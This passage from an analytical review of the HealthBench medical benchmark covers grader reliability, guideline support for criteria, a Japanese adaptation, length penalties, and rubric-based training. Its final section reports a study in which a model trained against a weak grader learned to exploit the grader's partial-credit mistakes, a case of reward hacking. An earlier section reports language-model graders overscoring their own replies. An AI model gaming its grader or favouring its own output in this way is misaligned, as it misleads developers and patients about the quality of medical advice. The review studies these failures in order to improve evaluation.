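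If every model lost the same number of points, the rankings would still be sound, and in practice they are often close to sound. *Health-SCORE* (2026) graded its HealthBench replies with both GPT-4.1 and o3 and reached the same overall conclusions. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) found close agreement among graders on HealthBench Professional, with kappa between 0.74 and 0.88 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). For comparison, the two physicians in the Japanese study had a kappa of 0.51.

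Language models may therefore agree with one another more than doctors do, although these figures come from different tests. High agreement makes rankings stable, but the rankings can still be wrong because models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

Changing the grader can affect some models' scores more than others'. *Judging the Judges* (2026) graded the same saved replies from seven versions of a model to 3,931 English HealthBench conversations, first with GPT-4o mini and then with GLM-5.3-Flash. Scores were 0.7 to 5.1 points lower with the second grader, and they fell most for versions trained with a GPT model as the grader. The best version stayed first, but the fourth-place version moved up to second.

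Graders can also favor their own replies. Pombal and colleagues compared 12 graders on HealthBench with the majority verdict of five large models, after allowing for each grader's general strictness. By this measure, GPT-5 overscored its own replies by almost 5 points, the small Gemma 3 4B by nearly 11, and Llama 4 Maverick not at all. The five-model majority is a weak substitute for physicians, but a 5-point difference is enough to change the order of leading models.

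The evidence is mixed on whether this favoritism extends to other models from the same company, which matters because OpenAI's grader scores OpenAI's models. GPT-5 scored gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, slightly lower than its usual strictness would predict. But when the majority judged a criterion unmet, GPT-5 was 1.37 times as likely to pass it for gpt-oss-120b as for models from other companies. Pombal and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1, so neither result shows whether such favoritism affected OpenAI's original scores.

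Other medical tests show the same bias toward a grader's own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models rank their own and one another's answers to 620 questions from clinicians. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight, and the bias persisted when the team removed the scoring guide.

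Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no such favoritism on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese exams. The choice of grader explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. On twelve of the questions, grading stayed reliable when Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, and became much less reliable when Lin removed both. HealthBench has no official answers, but some of its criteria work much like them, such as one that names a specific dose. The choice of grader probably matters less for those than for criteria about whether a reply was clear or cautious enough.

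Instructions can differ slightly even when the grader is the same. According to Hisada and colleagues, OpenAI's published code gives the grader each criterion's point value, while Pombal and colleagues say their graders did not see the points. A Medmarks score therefore can't be compared with one from OpenAI's 2025 charts to decide which model is better. Someone would have to grade both models' replies again with the same grader and instructions.

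## Whether the criteria reward good medical answers

A grader could apply every criterion perfectly and still reward poor advice if the physician who wrote the criterion was wrong. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of stronger clinical evidence. If a criterion reflects a regional habit that trials don't support, or one doctor's personal quirk, models lose points for departing from it. Mutisya and colleagues think the problem is worst in low- and middle-income countries, where local guidelines may differ. They also find that HealthBench has little on neglected tropical diseases, infections that mostly affect poor communities.

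One proposal would link each criterion to a clinical practice guideline, in which a medical society or health agency sets out recommended care. The link would record the guideline's version, so that the criterion could change when the guideline does. Points would depend on the strength of the evidence under GRADE, a widely used rating system. Physicians would stay involved, and local circumstances could override the usual advice.

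Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, also criticize hand-written criteria as "subjective and difficult to scale". They built an automated system that turned a lung cancer guideline into 92 questions and 1,691 criteria. So deriving criteria from a guideline can work, at least for a disease with a detailed one. But just seven of the 92 questions concern decisions that the evidence only partly supports, and Chen and colleagues left out cases with no supporting evidence. Many HealthBench conversations are even further from any guideline. A lung cancer guideline won't cover how to answer a frightened person who has left out their age and symptoms.

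### How many criteria have guideline support

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, checked how far physicians' criteria already match guidelines by looking for a passage in a guideline or similar document to support each of the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional.

| Result | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A passage supports the criterion | 881 |
| The document has nothing on the subject | 67 |
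| The document contradicts the criterion | 28 |
| The document reports a lack of consensus or evidence | 9 |
| The criterion isn't clinical (formatting, asking for context) | 150 |

Of the 985 clinical criteria, 89% had support and about 3% contradicted a guideline. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did the sorting and searching. Kaul and Khurshid verified all 150 non-clinical cases, inspected the rest of the work by hand, and lowered the 89% figure to 86% to allow for errors.

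This is good evidence that the criteria aren't mostly personal quirks. It is weaker evidence against regional bias, since a criterion can match an American guideline and still be a poor fit for a clinic in Kenya. The check also covers only what physicians wrote, so it can't reveal important points they forgot.

It also tests the successor, HealthBench Professional, rather than the original HealthBench. The clinicians' questions in HealthBench Professional are probably closer to what guidelines cover. About 13% of its criteria are non-clinical, while 28% of the original's criteria judge context awareness, communication or instruction following, where guidelines offer less help. These categories don't match exactly, but a smaller share of the original's criteria would probably have guideline support.

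### Guidelines and what happens to patients

Kaul and Khurshid suspect that their 89% reflects physicians falling back on official documents when they write marking criteria, instead of using all their experience. Large studies find that actual care follows guidelines only about 55–60% of the time. The comparison is loose, because the 89% counts statements that a document supports, while the 55–60% counts care that patients received. Kaul and Khurshid also acknowledge that care can fall short of a guideline because a doctor is out of date.

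More broadly, they want developers to train and test models on what happened to real patients after treatment. They argue that medicine exists to improve patients' health, so neither opinions nor guidelines should be the final standard.

They illustrate the problem with a published case. An 87-year-old woman had heart failure, swollen feet and low potassium. One of her heart drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took for the swelling was lowering her potassium further. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and she improved. OpenEvidence, a medical assistant that cites guidelines, recommended more furosemide. ChatGPT for Clinicians advised stopping or tapering the diltiazem for a different reason, but it didn't connect the drug with the swelling or suggest less furosemide. A criterion copied from a heart failure guideline could therefore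 reward the worse answer.

Kaul and Khurshid chose this single case to make their point, so it can't show how often this happens. It does illustrate what Mutisya and colleagues' proposal would miss if it did not allow for local circumstances or plan to add data on outcomes later.

Kaul and Khurshid also point out that HealthBench has no measure of truth other than physicians' opinions. They looked at 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two physicians each judged whether a reply was factually accurate. All three agreed in 66% of cases. GPT-4.1's accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 66%, if it was wrong in all the remaining cases, to 100%, if it was right in all of them. Neither extreme is likely, but nothing in HealthBench can narrow the range.

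HealthBench is typical in this respect. Kaul and Khurshid started from a review of 4,609 clinical evaluations of language models and found only 16 reusable tests of treatment decisions that used real outcomes. They recommend asking models to predict the results of past randomized trials. That would be a valuable separate test, but it couldn't replace HealthBench, because many users in HealthBench's conversations want to make sense of a symptom, and few trials compare ways of explaining one. Kaul and Khurshid also accept that people should judge qualities such as empathy.

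### Applying HealthBench in Japan

Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, tested how well HealthBench suits another health system. GPT-4.1 translated all 5,000 conversations into Japanese, answered them, and graded its own answers against the original English criteria. It scored 44.6%, compared with the 47.9% OpenAI had reported for the original conversations. The largest drop was in the global health theme, from 39.8% to 33.8%.

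The team then had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each conversation and its criteria suited Japan.

| | Conversations | Sets of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Usable as they are | 4,106 | 1,956 |
| Need adjustment | 716 | 2,855 |
| Unusable | 133 | 189 |

Hisada and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that over 60% of the criteria need adapting or don't fit at all. There are 5,000 labels, the same as the number of conversations, so Gemini apparently gave one label to each conversation's whole set of criteria. A set could need adjustment because of a single foreign phone number.

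Three of their examples show what a poor fit looks like:

- **Food.** A person with newly diagnosed diabetes asked what to eat. The reply suggested fish, tofu and natto, a Japanese dish of fermented soybeans. The grader rejected it because it didn't mention foods such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt. But the criterion also required advice to eat more protein in order to feel full, and the reply didn't give that either.
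- **Crisis lines.** Some criteria for suicidal users require an American or Russian hotline number, which is useless to someone in Japan.
- **Drugs.** One criterion asks the reply to distinguish short-term use of clobetasol, a strong steroid, without supervision from longer use under a doctor. Gemini called this inappropriate because clobetasol needs a prescription in Japan. It needs one in the United States too, so this criterion may be questionable in both countries, or the user may already have the drug.

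The hotline example also shows a weakness in the method, because some of the mismatch comes from the translation rather than from HealthBench. A Russian number is probably right for a user writing in Russian, and it became wrong only when the team translated the conversation into Japanese.

No Japanese doctor checked the translations, the grades or the labels. The 3.3-point drop could reflect criteria that don't fit Japan, but it could also reflect poor translation, weaker answers in Japanese or grading errors from mixing two languages. Comparing scores on the conversations that suit Japan with scores on the others would help separate these causes. The study gives good reason for a country to adapt the criteria before using HealthBench to choose a model, but its 60% isn't a reliable estimate of how many need changing.

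### Points for saying more

HealthBench's scoring rule favors fuller replies, and so does the balance of its criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort the criteria by type. About 76% of the points are for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a suitable tone, and only 22.5% are for avoiding something or getting the facts right.

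The imbalance is hard to avoid because a physician can list the facts a reply should contain but can't predict every way it might be wrong, rambling or overconfident.

Lin also used the same Taiwanese exam questions, none of them medical, to test whether graders reward length itself. Within a single question, longer answers tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.60 to 0.74, because they covered more of the criteria. Using more words to make the same points did not raise a model's score. Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's, but their average scores were almost the same, at 0.868 and 0.875 respectively.

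If this also holds for HealthBench, padding alone won't raise a score, but adding relevant points will. Even that effect is hard to see among small models, for which *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports correlations of no more than 0.08 between length and HealthBench score. The models' average replies ranged only from 1,157 to 1,700 characters, so the result is weak evidence about models that write several thousand.

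OpenAI introduced a length adjustment with HealthBench Professional. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives the formula:

**adjusted score = score − rate × (characters in the reply − 2,000)**

*InclusionMed* explains that testers adjust each reply's score for length before averaging. A reply of 2,000 characters, roughly 300 words of English, keeps its score. Each additional 1,000 characters lowers the score by 2.94 points on HealthBench Professional and 7.84 on HealthBench Hard, and shorter replies gain points at the same rates. So a 4,000-character reply loses about 6 points on the first and 16 on the second.

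The length adjustment can change which model scores higher. On HealthBench Hard, KMed-31B's replies averaged about 4,100 characters and GPT-5.6 Sol's about 1,700. Before the adjustment, KMed-31B scored about 42 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 39, as estimated from the reply lengths. After it, KMed-31B trailed by 16 points, with 25.3 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 41.2.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* reports that OpenAI based its length adjustment on how scores changed when models wrote at different levels of detail. The paper, by a Chinese team, applies the same method to its own benchmark and finds a rise of 5.8 points per 1,000 characters, about twice the rate for HealthBench Professional. The method is sensible because it avoids penalizing a model simply for being both better and wordier than another. But a more detailed reply usually contains more useful points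 as well as more words, so the adjustment penalizes useful information along with padding.

The length penalty also does little to discourage a model from adding a sentence that meets a criterion. In the button-battery example from the first section, asking when the child swallowed the battery earns 3 of 25 points, or 12 percentage points. A 100-character question would lower the score by only 0.3 points at the rate for HealthBench Professional and 0.8 at the rate for HealthBench Hard. The penalty outweighs the gain only when a model writes a lot of text that earns no points.

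The formula gives an empty reply 5.9 points on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on Hard, before any penalties for missing content. The Chinese test avoids part of this problem by keeping any reply with a safety-critical error at zero, however short it is.

Developers are already designing systems around the length rule. Cruz and Rey-Blanco set theirs to write 2,000 to 3,000 characters in most cases and never more than 4,000, which may well make its replies easier to read.

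### What happens when a model trains on criteria

Criteria like HealthBench's can also be used to train models. The model writes several replies to each question, a grader scores them against the criteria, and training makes replies like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI studied whether this improves medical answers or only raises their scores.

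They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 12,500 medical questions. The criteria were generated automatically and came from RubricHub, a separate collection. They ran the training twice, changing only the grader. The weak grader, GPT-4o mini, gave grades that matched those of a panel of three leading models on 83% of criteria. The strong grader, gpt-oss-120b, matched the panel on 92%. At regular intervals they tested the model on the same 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

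| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak grader, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then fell. Mahmoud and colleagues write that the model lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from their scores is 19%. With the strong grader, the score rose until step 350 and then stayed about level.

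The scores given by the weak grader, GPT-4o mini, kept rising to the end of training because the model was learning to exploit the grader's mistakes. The grader often gave full credit for meeting half of a criterion, or for mentioning the right topic without making the required point. The panel unanimously rejected 39% of the model's newly earned credits early in training and 65% by the end.

This result supports HealthBench as an outside check. Its criteria came from other people, its conversations weren't in the training data, and it used a different grader, so tricks that worked on GPT-4o mini didn't all carry over. HealthBench scores peaked within 50 to 100 steps of the panel's scores, so a developer watching them would have stopped training near the right point instead of continuing, as the training score alone would have suggested. The fall was only 1.5 points, though, and the team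 trained the model once with each grader, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the untrained model with the final model from the strong-grader run, using questions like those in the training data. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of questions when given the criteria, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when judging without them.

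On HealthBench conversations the conflict was smaller but still present. Leaving out ties, judges with the criteria preferred the trained model in 68% of conversations, and judges without them preferred the untrained model in 57%. The judges without criteria also rated the replies from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.60 | 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.78 | 4.36 |
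| Conciseness | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.64 | 4.41 |

The trained model's replies were more complete and much longer, averaging 3,444 characters, up from 2,067. The length penalty used for HealthBench Professional would subtract 4 of the almost 10 points that the model gained, and the one used for HealthBench Hard would subtract all of them. Neither penalty was meant for this set of conversations, but the range shows how much the size of the improvement depends on how heavily longer replies are penalized.

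The drop in factual correctness is more worrying than the extra length, but the evidence for it is mixed. On the HealthBench criteria that check for errors, the trained model improved from 68.5% to 73.2%. But these criteria target mistakes that the physicians expected, so a model could avoid those and make others. The judges' instructions may explain part of the drop. Mahmoud and colleagues told the judges to pay special attention to false claims, and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. This is a reasonable way to judge medical answers, but it made the judges less likely to favor the trained model.

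No physicians compared the two models' replies, so the experiment doesn't show which model gives better medical advice. It does show that a model can gain almost 10 points on HealthBench while three leading language models rate its answers slightly lower overall than before. A developer who trains on such criteria therefore needs other evidence, such as doctors' blind preferences, before concluding that a higher HealthBench score means better medical advice.
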